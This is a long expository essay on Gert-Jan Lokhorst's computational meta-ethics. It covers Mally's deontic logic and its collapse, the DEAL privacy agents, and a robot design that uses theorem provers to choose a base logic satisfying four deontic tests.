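# Gert-Jan Lokhorst's computational meta-ethics and the meta-ethical robot

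## The proposal and the logic of obligation behind it

Computational meta-ethics is the use of computer programs to reason about moral reasoning. The Dutch philosopher and logician Gert-Jan Lokhorst sketched the idea in a 2011 paper, which describes a robot that can test the logic it uses to reason about obligation and reject a logic with unacceptable consequences. The robot exists only as a design, though Lokhorst did run the software at its core. The robot's moral principles stay fixed while the logic underneath them changes, in particular the meaning of "if … then".

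Lokhorst's *Curriculum Vitæ* (2018) lists degrees in medicine and philosophy from Rotterdam, fourteen years of teaching there, and posts at Delft University of Technology from 2004. His specialities include deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. By 2011 he had spent more than a decade working on a rather disreputable system of deontic logic that the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published in 1926, and he gave the robot that system's principles.

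### Why a robot should examine its standards

Computers and robots operate on battlefields, in hospitals, in law enforcement and in electronic business negotiation, and Lokhorst holds that they ought to behave well there. He argues that a machine is sure to behave well only if it can itself reason about right and wrong from a set of moral standards. The philosopher James Moor calls such a machine an "explicit ethical agent". But the standards may be inconsistent, demanding and forbidding the same act, or incomplete, failing to cover the case at hand, or inappropriate in the light of other standards. A robot that merely applied its standards would carry these faults into its actions, so Lokhorst concludes that it would be desirable for the robot to have some capacity to examine them.

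Lokhorst presents the premise about explicit reasoning cautiously, as something one might argue, and the caution is warranted. A lift has no moral standards, yet it rarely hurts anyone because its engineers worked out beforehand how to make it safe. The premise is more plausible for machines that face situations nobody anticipated. Even if someone should examine the standards, it doesn't follow that the robot should. Lokhorst's answer is that the standards may need examining either at the design stage or in use, and that computers will do this more easily and reliably than people. But that supports giving designers a software tool at least as much as it supports building the capacity into the robot.

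Most of the faults in a list of do's and don'ts depend on the logic used to draw conclusions from it. The same list can be harmless under one logic and absurd under another, so anyone examining the list has to examine the logic too.

Lokhorst places this task at the end of a track with four stages:

1. informal moral reasoning, in which people think about what they must, may and must not do;
2. formal moral reasoning, in which deontic logic supplies symbols and rules for the same thoughts;
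3. automated moral reasoning, in which a program carries out the derivations;
4. automated reasoning about automated moral reasoning, which is what he means by computational meta-ethics.

Several researchers had already worked on automated moral reasoning by 2011, Lokhorst among them. Hardly anyone had tried the last stage.

In philosophy, "meta-ethics" means the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true or known. One of its questions is whether "stealing is wrong" states a fact or expresses an attitude. Lokhorst uses the word for reasoning about moral reasoning, much as metamathematics is reasoning about systems of mathematical proof. A typical question in his sense is whether a given set of principles about duty allows one to derive that whatever happens ought to happen. One can answer this without any view on the nature of moral facts, and for Mally's system the answer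 is yes.

### Mally's five principles

Mally (1879–1944) wanted an exact system of ethics and thought it had to rest on axioms for "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally’s Deontic Logic* describes the result as the first formal system of deontic logic. The system concerns what ought to be the case and only indirectly what anybody ought to do. Mally built it by adding five principles to the classical logic of his day.

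In Lokhorst's 2011 paper, OA means "it is obligatory that A", and u stands for "that which is unconditionally obligatory". "A requires B" is short for A → OB. The signs &, ~ and ↔ mean "and", "not" and "if and only if".

| No. | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If A requires B, and B implies C, then A requires C | ((A → OB) & (B → C)) → (A → OC) |
| 2 | If A requires B and also requires C, it requires both together | ((A → OB) & (A → OC)) → (A → O(B & C)) |
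| 3 | A requires B exactly when "if A then B" is itself obligatory | (A → OB) ↔ O(A → B) |
| 4 | What is unconditionally obligatory is obligatory | Ou |
| 5 | What is unconditionally obligatory does not require its own negation | ~(u → O~u) |

If the medicine cabinet on a hospital ward ought to be shut, and a shut cabinet means that the drugs are out of a child's reach, then by principle 1 the drugs ought to be out of reach. Principle 2 lets one combine requirements. Principle 3 equates "if there are opioids on the ward, the cabinet ought to be shut" with "it ought to be that, if there are opioids on the ward, the cabinet is shut". These three principles only let one derive obligations from other obligations, so Mally added principle 4 to provide at least one to start from. Principle 5 is meant to keep obligations free of contradiction.

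The problem arises because Mally read A → B as material implication, the classical "if … then", which is true whenever A is false or B is true. On that reading, "if the moon is made of cheese, the cabinet is open" is true whether or not the cabinet is open. More generally, a false sentence implies every sentence, and any sentence implies every true one.

### How the collapse comes about

Let A be "the cabinet is open", and suppose that a nurse has forgotten to shut it.

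1. The cabinet is open, so A is true.
2. A material conditional with a true second part is true. So u → A.
3. By principle 4, u is obligatory.
4. Principle 1 carries an obligation over to whatever the obligatory thing implies. So A is obligatory: the cabinet ought to be open.

(Formally, the last step is principle 1 with Ou, u and A substituted for A, B and C.) This proves A → OA. For the converse, let A be "the cabinet is shut", and suppose that A is obligatory but false.

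1. A material conditional with a false first part is true. So A → ~u.
2. A is obligatory, so by principle 1 its consequence ~u is obligatory as well.
3. Then u → O~u is also true, because its second part is true.
4. Principle 5 denies exactly this. So the supposition was wrong, and if the cabinet ought to be shut, it is shut.

The two derivations together give A ↔ OA for any A, not just for statements about cabinets, which logicians call deontic collapse. It follows that the nurse's lapse is a duty and that no duty can be broken. Lokhorst (1999) wrote in *Ernst Mally’s Deontik (1926)* that the operator O then has "a purely decorative function".

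Mally partly anticipated this, though the formula A ↔ OA does not occur in his book. He marked thirteen of his theorems as surprising, and the ones that surprised him most equate the unconditionally obligatory with the true. He kept them because he believed he had found a notion of correct willing, or willing in accordance with the facts, that differs from the everyday notion of obligation.

The mathematician Karl Menger derived this theorem in 1939. He objected that it makes the sign for "ought" superfluous, since one may insert or cancel the sign anywhere in a formula. This clashes with ordinary usage and, Menger added, with a correct remark of Mally's own. A nurse may have a duty to either shut the cabinet or stand guard over it, without having a duty to do either one in particular. Mally had insisted on that difference, but his system erases it. Lokhorst later made it one of the robot's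 tests. *A Logic of the Doubtful on Optative and Imperative Logic* was reprinted in a volume of selected papers (Menger 1979) with a note on its "obvious shortcomings", but the theorem against Mally stands.

Almost all deontic logicians have sided with Menger. According to *Mally's Deontic Logic* (Lokhorst and Goble, 2004), they generally require at a minimum that neither A → OA nor OA → A be derivable in a deontic logic.

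### The principles or the logic

A derivation needs both premises and rules, so the fault may lie with Mally's five principles or with the base logic, the non-deontic logic to which he added them. Menger suspected the logic and named its restriction to two truth values as one reason for the failure. Lokhorst was more definite in 1999, writing that Mally's reliance on classical logic led him into trouble.

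Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari (2026) examine the principles more closely in the January revision of the encyclopedia entry *Mally's Deontic Logic*. The formula A → OA follows from principles 1 and 4, or from 1 and 3, and OA → A follows from 1 and 5. So 1, 4 and 5 suffice for the whole collapse, as do 1, 3 and 5, and principle 2 is not needed. They also cite a 2013 article by Stefania Centrone showing that, even in classical logic, principles 1 to 4 do not yield OA → A, and principles 1, 2 and 5 do not yield A → OA. Because 4 and 5 look sound on their own, they blame 1 and 3 for the collapse.

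The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also has a counterexample to principle 1. In it, John ought to go to jail if he has stolen, but he is ill and, as things stand, will die if he goes to jail. Principle 1 then implies that if John has stolen, he ought to die. The entry connects this result with material implication. But in the example, going to jail would actually lead to John's death, so it is doubtful that another reading of "if" would remove the problem, and principle 1 may be too strong on any reading.

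The case against principle 3 is more technical. If there are no opioids on the ward, the material conditional "if there are opioids on the ward, the cabinet ought to be shut" is automatically true, but whether the corresponding rule is in force surely does not depend on today's stock. A shorter objection comes from substituting A for B, which makes principle 3 equate A → OA with O(A → A). Anyone who accepts principle 3 and the second formula, which seems only to require respect for a tautology, must therefore accept that the facts are obligatory.

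Dropping principle 3 alone would not prevent the collapse, since principles 1, 4 and 5 already produce it. One can repair the principles more thoroughly and keep classical logic, but for the robot Lokhorst left Mally's principles unchanged and changed the meaning of the arrow instead.

### Three other readings of "if … then"

Strict implication is the oldest remedy. A strictly implies B when it is impossible for A to be true and B false. "If this is a square, it has four sides" passes, and "if the moon is made of cheese, the cabinet is open" does not. The derivation of A → OA given above now breaks at its second step, because an open cabinet does not make it impossible for u to hold with the cabinet shut. Unfortunately there is a detour, which Lokhorst and Goble spell out:

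1. Trivially, OA → OA. By principle 3, O(OA → A).
2. In the usual strict logics any conditional strictly implies any tautology of the form C → C. So OA → A implies A → A.
3. Principle 1 carries the obligation across, which gives O(A → A).
4. By principle 3 again, A → OA.

Strict implication removes the accidental connections but keeps some necessary ones in which the premise is just as irrelevant to the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* gives the example of inferring, from the premise that the moon is made of green cheese, that either it is raining in Ecuador or it is not.

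Intuitionistic logic instead equates truth with having a proof. "If a number is divisible by four, it is even" holds because any proof that a number is divisible by four can be turned into a proof that it is even, by rewriting 4k as 2 × 2k. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* describes the system as classical logic without the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", or equivalently without the step from ~~A to A. The derivation of OA → A needs that step. Supposing that A is obligatory and false still leads to a contradiction, so A cannot be false, but an intuitionist cannot conclude from this that A is true. The derivation of A → OA still works, since intuitionists accept that a true sentence follows from anything. A robot using intuitionistic logic would therefore allow for broken duties, but it would still infer that the cabinet ought to be open from the fact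 that it is open.

Relevance logic requires a connection between the two parts of a conditional. There is one in "if the cabinet is open, the drugs in it are within reach" but not in "if the moon is made of cheese, the cabinet is open". Its main system, R, enforces this by tracking which assumptions a proof uses. If we assume A and then u, we still have A, but we didn't use u to get it, so R does not let us conclude u → A. This requirement blocks step 2 in the derivation of A → OA. It also blocks step 1 in the derivation of OA → A, which moves from "A is false" to A → ~u. Step 2 of the detour through strict implication fails as well, because A → A can be proved without using OA → A.

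Blocking the known derivations does not rule out others. To do that, Lokhorst and Goble used a table with six truth values, 0 to 5, which they found with the computer program MaGIC. The values 1, 3 and 5 count as true, and every theorem of R plus Mally's principles takes one of these whatever values its letters have. When A has the value 1, OA and A → OA both have the value 0. When A has the value 2, OA has the value 1 and OA → A has the value 2. Since 0 and 2 do not count as true, neither formula is a theorem, and the collapse does not follow.

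It is less clear how much else the relevant version improves. Mally had sorted his theorems into plausible and surprising ones, and Lokhorst and Goble found twelve mismatches between that sorting and the relevant version. Mally's original system has thirteen, one for each surprising theorem. The comparison is slightly unfair to relevance logic, because Mally failed to list A → OA as surprising when he met it in another notation, so losing it counts as a mismatch. Still, the relevant version shares most of the known problems of a related system by the American logician Alan Ross Anderson, and in 1999 Lokhorst declined to defend any of the systems he had compared.

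## The 2002 work with Jeroen van den Hoven on formalising moral discourse

Before a computer can examine moral rules, somebody has to write them down in symbols. Lokhorst worked on this with Jeroen van den Hoven, a philosopher of computer ethics who later became a professor at Delft. In *Deontic Logic and Computer‐Supported Computer Ethics*, Van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002) analyse what moral arguments about information technology have in common, propose a logic for them, and indicate how one might build information systems that implement it. Their logic, called DEAL (deontic epistemic action logic), combines the logics of obligation, knowledge or belief, and action.

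They involved computers because they thought that in a large organisation "manual reasoning quickly gets overwhelmed", even though it is usually easy to decide whether one clerk may show a file to another. Vincent Wiegel gives an example in *SophoLab* (2007), a doctoral thesis that van den Hoven supervised with Lokhorst as adviser. He follows the purchase of a house with a mortgage and a life-insurance policy, and counts twenty parties that handle the paperwork. Some of them need the buyer's medical details, but others should not see them.

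### Obligation, knowledge and action

DEAL draws on existing modal logics. A modal logic adds an operator to ordinary logic, such as "it is necessary that" or "it is obligatory that", which turns one sentence into another. Wiegel restates DEAL's operators as follows.

| Sign | Reading |
|---|---|
| O(A) | it is obligatory that A |
| P(A) | it is permissible that A, short for ~O(~A) |
| F(A) | it is forbidden that A, short for O(~A) |
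| Ba A | agent a believes that A |
| Ka A | agent a knows that A |
| [a STIT: A] | agent a sees to it that A |

Mally had only the first of these, applied to states of affairs, which is not enough to express rules about privacy. A patient may tell an insurer about his bad liver, but his physician may not do so without his consent. In both cases the insurer learns about the liver. If only that result could be called permissible or forbidden, it would have to be called both. The cases differ in who brings the result about, so the language must be able to represent agents and actions. It must also represent knowledge, because the result is that somebody knows something.

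In symbols, and without a subscript that Wiegel uses for the kind of action, the rule for physicians is:

∀x ∀y ∀z ((Physician(y, x) & ~Consent(x)) → F([y STIT: Kz A(x)]))

It is easiest to read from the inside outwards.

1. A(x) is a fact about the patient x, such as the state of x's liver.
2. Kz A(x) means that z knows this fact.
3. [y STIT: Kz A(x)] means that y sees to it that z knows it.
4. The F in front makes it forbidden for y to do this.
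5. Physician(y, x) & ~Consent(x) is the condition under which the prohibition applies: y is x's physician, and x has not consented.
6. ∀x ∀y ∀z, "for every x, y and z", extends the rule to all patients, physicians and recipients.

Writing the rule out exposes gaps that are easy to miss in English. The formula allows z to be the patient. Another of Wiegel's formulas obliges physicians to inform patients of any fact about their health, so if a patient has not given consent, the physician both must and must not tell him about his own liver. The rule needs the condition that z is not x. K is also slightly too narrow, because people can only know what is true. A physician who passes on a mistaken diagnosis doesn't make the insurer know anything, so covering that case would require B. A third formula allows anyone who has a right to grant it to others, which conflicts with Wiegel's own table of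 roles, where the insurer's medical underwriter may use medical data but not delegate that right.

All these mistakes are easy to repair. They show that people can still make mistakes when they write rules formally, though someone else can at least check the rules.

### Permission to use the copier

Lokhorst had first tried to do without modal operators. His *Reasoning About Actions and Obligations in First-Order Logic* (1996) treats "permitted" as an ordinary predicate, like "red", that applies to the name of an action. To say that Ann may use the copier, one turns the sentence "Ann uses the copier" into the name "Ann's use of the copier" and says that what it names is permitted. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had proposed something similar in 1951 but gave it up because he couldn't see how to express permission to permit. Lokhorst solved this by giving permissions names as well.

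The advantage of this approach is that parts of it are easy to run on a computer. Ronald M. Lee had already written DX, a program for reasoning about bureaucratic rules, in Prolog. In this programming language one states facts and "if" rules and lets the machine derive the answers, a style known as logic programming. (The 2011 robot does not use it.) One rule in Lee's notation is:

permit(X: permit(Y: use-copier)) if chair(X)

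It means that a chair may permit anyone to use the copier. DX came first, and Lokhorst worked out afterwards what logic it contained.

That logic turned out to be too weak. It could not express that somebody ought to refrain from an action, or that whoever does one thing ought to do another. "Forbidden" and "permitted" were separate predicates, and no axiom ruled out an action being both. Lokhorst therefore added "not", "and" and "or" for actions, and defined "forbidden" as "obligatory not to" and "permitted" as "not forbidden". With some further axioms, the system included much of standard deontic logic, the textbook modal logic of obligation. But negation and identity are hard to handle in Prolog, and he concluded that the advantages for implementation "are quickly lost" as the logic is extended. In 2002 he and van den Hoven used modal operators from the start and looked to newer research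 on running modal logics on computers.

### Privacy in a life-insurance application

Wiegel, van den Hoven and Lokhorst applied DEAL to a test case, an application for life insurance, in a 2005 paper that Wiegel reprinted with light changes as a chapter of his thesis. The applicant sends the insurer personal details and, separately, a medical form. An underwriter reads the form and may consult the insurer's physician, who needs the applicant's written consent before asking the applicant's own physician a specific question. Even this simplified case has five roles and six items of data. Among other errors, the insurer may ask about something the consent does not cover, or the applicant may put the medical form in the wrong envelope.

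The three authors modelled the information in a medical file as an agent, a program that grants or refuses requests and notifies people who have a right to hear of a change. Normally the file is passive and an employee decides who may see it. They argued that an employee, unlike the program, has interests to look after besides privacy. Each item of data also carries a label for the sphere of life in which the applicant disclosed it, so what a patient tells a physician is not automatically available for setting a premium. The authors took the idea of spheres from the political philosopher Michael Walzer.

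They built the agents with JACK, a commercial software package based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of belief, desire and intention. A typical run goes like this:

1. Somebody requests information, or an item of data changes. The authors held that nothing else sets off moral reasoning about information.
2. The software collects the plans that can handle this type of event. A plan is a prepared sequence of steps, and an obligation is one kind of plan.
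3. It checks whether each plan applies to the case at hand, for example whether Dr Elby really is the physician of the patient Drostel.
4. If several plans remain, such as informing an interested party and protecting the patient's privacy, it has to choose between them.

The fourth step is the morally interesting one. The software can follow the order in which the programmer listed the plans, follow a ranking the programmer gave them, or call on a further plan that weighs the reasons on each side. In the paper's example this further plan is empty, so the software falls back on the order or ranking, which means the programmer had settled the conflict of duties beforehand.

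The authors concluded that all the relevant moral notions can be put into executable code. The individual plans were simple, and their conditions usually had one to four logical variables, but the web of plans and events soon became hard to follow, even with the help of software. The work demonstrates feasibility, but they did not measure whether such a system leaks less confidential information than an ordinary office does.

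Wiegel used DEAL as a specification language, a precise way of stating what the software should do, and translated the formulas into code by hand, so the agents did not reason in DEAL itself. No compiler for modal logic existed, and deciding whether a modal formula is valid can take impractically long. He read "if A then B" in two ways that suited the software, to mean either that B must hold before A can happen or that A triggers B. The choice between logics of "if … then", on which Mally's system had failed, did not come up. One of the propositions attached to his thesis is that combinations of modal logics are excellent for modelling moral behaviour but "of little use in implementing" it, a less hopeful view than that of 2002. Research on implementing such logics continued, and *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents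 a framework with tool support for engineering deontic logics and ethical reasoners.

### Experiments in SophoLab

SophoLab was Wiegel's name for a laboratory in which philosophers would test theories by programming them. One experiment concerned negative commands such as "thou shalt not kill". A programmer can tell an agent to make a specific movement, such as raising its arm, but killing is a class of actions, including shooting and strangling, that have the same outcome. Wiegel concluded that such commands concern outcomes. To obey one, an agent would have to foresee the results of each of its plans and check them against a list of forbidden results. He thought this feasible only in narrow domains where the designers know most of the consequences in advance.

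Another experiment compared two ethical theories. Utilitarians judge actions by the total welfare they produce. An act-utilitarian chooses the best action given what everyone else does, while a rule-utilitarian follows the rule that would be best if all rule-utilitarians followed it. The economist John Harsanyi had argued in 1982 that society is better off with rule-utilitarianism. In his example, 1,000 people favour a measure, 800 oppose it, and voting is a minor inconvenience. An act-utilitarian supporter will vote only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to vote, because only then would her vote decide the result. That is very unlikely, so most supporters stay at home and the measure fails. Rule-utilitarians can choose only between everybody voting and nobody voting, so they all vote and the measure passes.

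When Wiegel tried to program this, he found that Harsanyi had not explained how the act-utilitarians form their expectations about each other, or why they should be unable to coordinate if rule-utilitarians can. Also, 801 votes would have been enough, so the other 199 rule-utilitarians could have used the time for something else.

Wiegel set up two parties, one of act-utilitarians and one of rule-utilitarians, whose members could either vote or do something else of value. According to Harsanyi, the rule-utilitarians should achieve the higher total utility. Wiegel added adjustable parameters for details the theory didn't specify, and he varied the cost of information, the size of the group, the way agents decide under uncertainty and their inclination towards particular actions.

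Harsanyi's conclusion did not hold in general. Act-utilitarians did better as the group grew and as information became cheaper, and a slight change to their decision rule greatly improved their results. Rule-utilitarianism was much more egalitarian. Wiegel tentatively concluded that, as far as information is concerned, the two theories are the ends of a single scale.

Because he had to fill the gaps himself, the results depend partly on his choices. They support the claim that Harsanyi's argument needs further assumptions more strongly than the claim that act-utilitarianism is superior. As Wiegel points out, an experiment that shows which theory yields more utility can't show that more utility is morally better. Still, this work used a computer to compare ethical theories, whereas the robot of 2011 compares only logics.

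### Machine ethics and the charge of being too mechanical

In the 2000s a small field called machine ethics formed around the question of how to build morality into computers. Wiegel adopts a classification by James Moor, a member of his doctoral committee. An ethical impact agent merely affects people, as a transmission tower might affect their health. An implicit ethical agent is designed so that it can't break certain moral rules. The next level is the explicit ethical agent, which Lokhorst's argument for the robot requires, followed by the full ethical agent, which makes moral judgements as human beings do. Wiegel aimed for explicit agents, but the basic version of his privacy software could not ignore an obligation, which fits Moor's description of an implicit agent better. Wiegel admitted that nobody had yet built a complete explicit agent.

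In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello made a similar proposal, to use mechanised deontic logic to keep robots within an ethical code. Moor and Terrell Ward Bynum had reprinted van den Hoven and Lokhorst's paper in their collection *Cyberphilosophy*. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen drew on the paper for their 2008 book on moral machines, and Ronald Arkin used it for his book on autonomous military robots.

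The main objection to machines of this kind is that they are too mechanical. People know when to tell a white lie or hold something back, and a fixed set of rules leaves no room for that. Wiegel and his co-authors replied that ethicists have not been specific enough, since a programmer can implement any subtlety that someone can express. They added that some extra strictness may do no harm, because many lies told to help another person fail to do so, and people often invent their exceptions afterwards.

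The second reply is reasonable for an insurance office, but less so for a casualty department. Applied strictly, the formula above forbids a physician from telling an ambulance crew about an unconscious patient's allergy. One can add an exception for emergencies, as the first reply suggests, but somebody has to think of it in time. That reply assumes that all moral subtleties can be put into rules, which the critics doubt.

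Van den Hoven had reservations of his own. In *Computer Ethics and Moral Methodology*, he rejects "quasi-algorithmic procedures of moral decision making" and favours wide reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit each other. His view is compatible with DEAL if people use this method to settle the rules and the software only applies them, but then the software does none of the reasoning that justifies the rules.

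Wiegel wrote that he did not intend to build anything close to human moral reasoning, and in later work he and Jan van den Berg did not claim to match it. Lokhorst became more pessimistic. In *Robotethiek en Robo-ethiek*, a lecture given in Utrecht, Lokhorst (2013) noted that Moor had recommended explicit ethical agents as the model for robot ethics, but he himself called them a "fata morgana". He argued that a robot that had to calculate the consequences of its actions, and the consequences of those, would have no stopping point, and that one that followed several duties would have no way to resolve conflicts between them. The Geneva Conventions are no help either, as they require soldiers to spare non-combatants but rely on common sense to recognise them. Lokhorst thought implicit agents more promising, provided people first made such rules as clear as the rules of chess.

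## How the meta-ethical robot chooses a logic

In *Computational Meta-Ethics* (2011), Lokhorst divides the robot's reasoning system into nine modules. Seven contain one base logic each, an eighth contains Mally's five principles, and the ninth, Meta, tests whether a base logic gives acceptable results when combined with the principles. The robot can switch the base logics on and off, but Mally's principles and Meta are fixed, so if a base logic fails the test, the robot can only try another one.

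Lokhorst first presented the design at a conference in Barcelona in July 2009. *Minds and Machines* published his paper in 2011 and printed an erratum later that year.

### The seven base logics

| Module | How it treats "if A then B" |
|---|---|
| S°T | Strict implication: it is impossible for A to be true and B false |
| Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic | Truth comes in degrees, and the conditional is fully true if B is at least as true as A |
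| H | Intuitionistic: any proof of A can be turned into a proof of B |
| R | Relevant: the proof of B has to use A |
| RM | R plus A → (A → A) |
| RM3 | R plus (~A & B) → (A → B) and A ∨ (A → B) |
| KR | R plus (A & ~A) → B |

The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz allowed sentences to be partly true. Suppose "the ward is quiet" is true to degree 0.7 and "the patients are asleep" is true to degree 0.5. The conditional "if the ward is quiet, the patients are asleep" is then true to degree 0.8, which is 1 minus the difference of 0.2. This system is common in fuzzy logic today.

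S°T and Łukasiewicz's infinite-valued logic are each the weakest member of a family. Whatever follows in a weak logic also follows in every stronger one, so if Mally's principles have an unacceptable consequence in the weakest member, they have it in the whole family. S°T's family includes all the well-known systems of strict implication that go back to the American logician C. I. Lewis. The Łukasiewicz family includes logics with two, three, four and more truth values. The two-valued one is classical logic, which Mally himself used, so the robot needs no separate module for it.

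KR is unusual among relevance logics because it includes the rule that a contradiction implies everything. Relevance logicians normally object to this rule because a contradiction such as "the cabinet is both open and shut" has nothing to do with, for example, a claim about the moon. But in KR, a sentence still doesn't imply everything just because it is false, or follow from everything just because it is true.

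Lokhorst chose these modules because they embody ideas available around 1930, and logicians have since proposed far too many systems to consider them all. The date only partly fits the relevance logics. The Russian logician Ivan Orlov axiomatised part of R in 1928, but RM, RM3 and KR came decades later.

### The four tests

Meta judges each base logic by four formulas. It wants the first three not to be derivable and the fourth to be derivable.

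- **T1, A → OA.** If the nurse has left the cabinet open, it ought to be open. This would turn every lapse into a duty.
- **T2, OA → A.** If the nurse ought to shut the cabinet, she does. A robot that reasoned this way would have no reason to check whether anyone had done what they should.
- **T3, O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB).** A visitor must wear a mask or stay off the ward. By T3, either she must wear a mask or she must stay off the ward. But the rule left the choice to her.
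- **D, OA → ~O~A.** If the nurse ought to stay on the ward, then it isn't also her duty to be somewhere else. Without D, the robot might have to obey two orders that nobody could obey together.

Lokhorst took the tests from Mally and his commentators. Menger had objected to T1 and T2, and Mally had rejected T3. Mally accepted the idea behind D, writing that "correct willing is free of contradictions", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His fifth principle was supposed to express this, but it only mentions u, whereas D covers every obligation.

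The first three tests concern general laws. A logic that passes T1 can still allow that some things are as they ought to be, as long as the fact that they are that way doesn't imply that they ought to be.

### How Meta reaches a verdict

In Lokhorst's test, Meta contained one theorem prover, Prover9, and two countermodel generators, Mace4 and MaGIC. MaGIC is particularly suitable for relevance logics. All three are general-purpose programs that are free to download.

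Prover9 reasons in classical logic, so Lokhorst needed a way to make it reason about other logics. He treated their formulas as objects, with names built up from smaller names. The name i(x, y) stands for "if x then y" and o(x) for "it is obligatory that x". A single predicate, P, means "is provable". Each axiom of the base logic and each of Mally's principles becomes a statement that formulas of a certain shape are provable. The rule that B follows from A and A → B also becomes a statement about P. To derive T1, Prover9 supposes that P(i(x, o(x))) is false for some x and searches for a contradiction.

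The test of a base logic goes as follows.

1. The robot connects the base logic and Mally's principles to Meta.
2. For each test formula, Meta starts the theorem prover and a countermodel generator side by side. Lokhorst prints a short script that does this with Prover9 and MaGIC.
3. One program looks for a derivation of the formula and the other for a structure in which the axioms hold and the formula fails. If the logic is consistent and the programs work properly, they can't both succeed, so Meta takes the result of whichever finishes.
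4. Meta accepts the logic as soon as it has countermodels to T1, T2 and T3 and a derivation of D.
5. Meta rejects the logic as soon as it has a derivation of T1, T2 or T3, or a countermodel to D.
6. Until one of these things happens, Meta remains undecided.

The robot needs four results to accept a logic but only one to reject it. It could therefore reject S°T after the first derivation, although Lokhorst worked out all four results for every logic.

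The indecision may last forever if the logic is undecidable, which means that no program can tell for every formula whether it is derivable. R and KR are both undecidable. A theorem prover that searches systematically will eventually find a derivation if there is one, and a countermodel generator will find a finite countermodel if there is one. If every formula had one or the other, running the two programs side by side would always give an answer, and the logic would be decidable. So R and KR must have formulas with neither a derivation nor a finite countermodel. Given such a formula, both programs go on searching forever, and someone watching them cannot tell whether an answer will ever come.

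Lokhorst admits that waiting like this would be unacceptable for a military or hospital robot, but none of his 28 combinations of logic and formula caused such a wait. He also says that one of the programs will always produce a result if the logic is decidable. That is slightly too strong, since some decidable logics have formulas that only infinite structures can refute, and the countermodel generators look for finite ones.

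### The same tools as in metaphysics

Lokhorst borrowed this method from earlier work. In 2007, Branden Fitelson and Edward Zalta used Prover9 to derive theorems, for example about possible worlds, from axioms about abstract objects. They called this computational metaphysics. In 2009, Florian Rabe and three colleagues used theorem provers and model generators to work out how different modal logics are related, which is even closer to what Meta does. Lokhorst assumed that the same tools would suit meta-ethics because he saw little reason to think it essentially different from metaphysics or metamathematics, let alone harder.

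The assumption is safe for the questions Meta has to answer, because they are all about derivability. Prover9's search does not depend on the letter o standing for duty, and it would be the same if o stood for "it is rumoured that". The search's success is therefore no evidence that these tools can handle a question that depends on what duty is.

### Only KR passes

In the table of results, a plus sign means that the formula is derivable from the base logic and Mally's principles, and a minus sign means that it is not.

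| Formula | S°T | Łukasiewicz | H | R | RM | RM3 | KR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1: A → OA | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| T2: OA → A | + | + | − | − | − | + | − |
| T3: O(A ∨ B) → (OA ∨ OB) | + | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| D: OA → ~O~A | + | + | + | − | − | + | + |

To pass, a logic needs three minus signs followed by a plus, and only KR has them.

**S°T and Łukasiewicz's logic** fail T1, T2 and T3. Both suffer the full deontic collapse, which explains the rest of their column. If A and OA are equivalent, T3 amounts to "if A or B, then A or B", and D to "if A, then not not A". These logics therefore get a plus sign for D, which excludes conflicts between duties, only because they make duties equivalent to facts. Lokhorst had examined strict implication in more detail in *Where Did Mally Go Wrong?* (2010). The result for Łukasiewicz's logic also bears on Menger's suspicion that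 Mally's trouble came from having only two truth values, since even infinitely many don't help if the conditional still allows any truth to follow from anything.

**Intuitionistic logic, H,** fails only T1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mally's Deontic Logic* show why it passes T2 and T3. If OA is read as ~~A, "it is not the case that not A", and u is any provable truth, all five of Mally's principles are provable in intuitionistic logic. But T2 becomes ~~A → A, which intuitionists reject, and T3 becomes ~~(A ∨ B) → (~~A ∨ ~~B), which they can't prove either. Mally's principles therefore can't imply T2 or T3.

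**R** fails only D. In the table with six truth values that Lokhorst and Goble used against the collapse, u has the value 2, and Ou and O~u both have the value 1, which counts as true. So the unconditionally obligatory and its opposite are both obligatory. Principle 5 doesn't forbid this, because it requires only that u → O~u be false, meaning that u doesn't require ~u. In classical logic, the truth of O~u would be enough to make that conditional true. In **R** it isn't, because O~u may have nothing to do with u. **R**'s strictness about relevance prevents the collapse of Mally's system, but it also greatly weakens his ban on conflicting duties.

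**RM** fails T3 and D. It fails T3 because (A → B) ∨ (B → A) is a theorem of RM, so of any two sentences, one implies the other. Suppose that "the visitor wears a mask" implies "the visitor stays off the ward". Then "the visitor wears a mask or stays off the ward" also implies that she stays off the ward. By principle 1, if she ought to do one or the other, she ought to stay off the ward. If the implication runs the other way, she ought to wear a mask. In either case, she no longer has a choice between the two.

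**RM3** fails T2 and T3. It contains RM, so T3 can be derived in it as it can in RM. Its additional axioms yield D, which rules out conflicting duties, but they also yield T2, which rules out broken duties.

**KR** does what R does and also secures D. The following is a sketch of how its extra axiom helps.

1. Suppose that A and ~A are both obligatory. Mally's principles allow one to combine obligations, so A & ~A is obligatory.
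2. In KR a contradiction implies everything. By principle 1, everything is then obligatory, including u → ~u.
3. By principle 3, if u → ~u is obligatory, u requires ~u.
4. Principle 5 denies that u requires ~u. So A and ~A can't both be obligatory.

R lacks the axiom used in step 2, so the conflict does not spread in R. The sketch omits a step, because in a relevance logic "OA and O~A are not both true" is weaker than the conditional OA → ~O~A. KR's extra axiom also makes it possible to derive the conditional from the weaker claim.

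A structure with only four truth values, 0 to 3, of which 1 and 3 count as true, shows that KR keeps facts and duties apart. If A has the value 1, then OA has the value 0, so A is true but not obligatory. If A has the value 2, then OA has the value 1, so A is obligatory but not true. The nurse can again leave the cabinet open without being right to do so.

### Whether the computer made it easier

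Lokhorst's test is some evidence for his claim that computers make this kind of reasoning easier and more reliable, but the evidence is more mixed than he suggests.

Prover9 dealt with S°T quickly, but it needed several hours to derive T1 and T2 in Łukasiewicz's logic. Each derivation is about a hundred lines long. The one for T1 has 96, and a typical step in it reads P(i(i(b,n(b)),x)). Lokhorst prints both derivations in an appendix, partly to show that it is inadvisable to do such reasoning without a computer.

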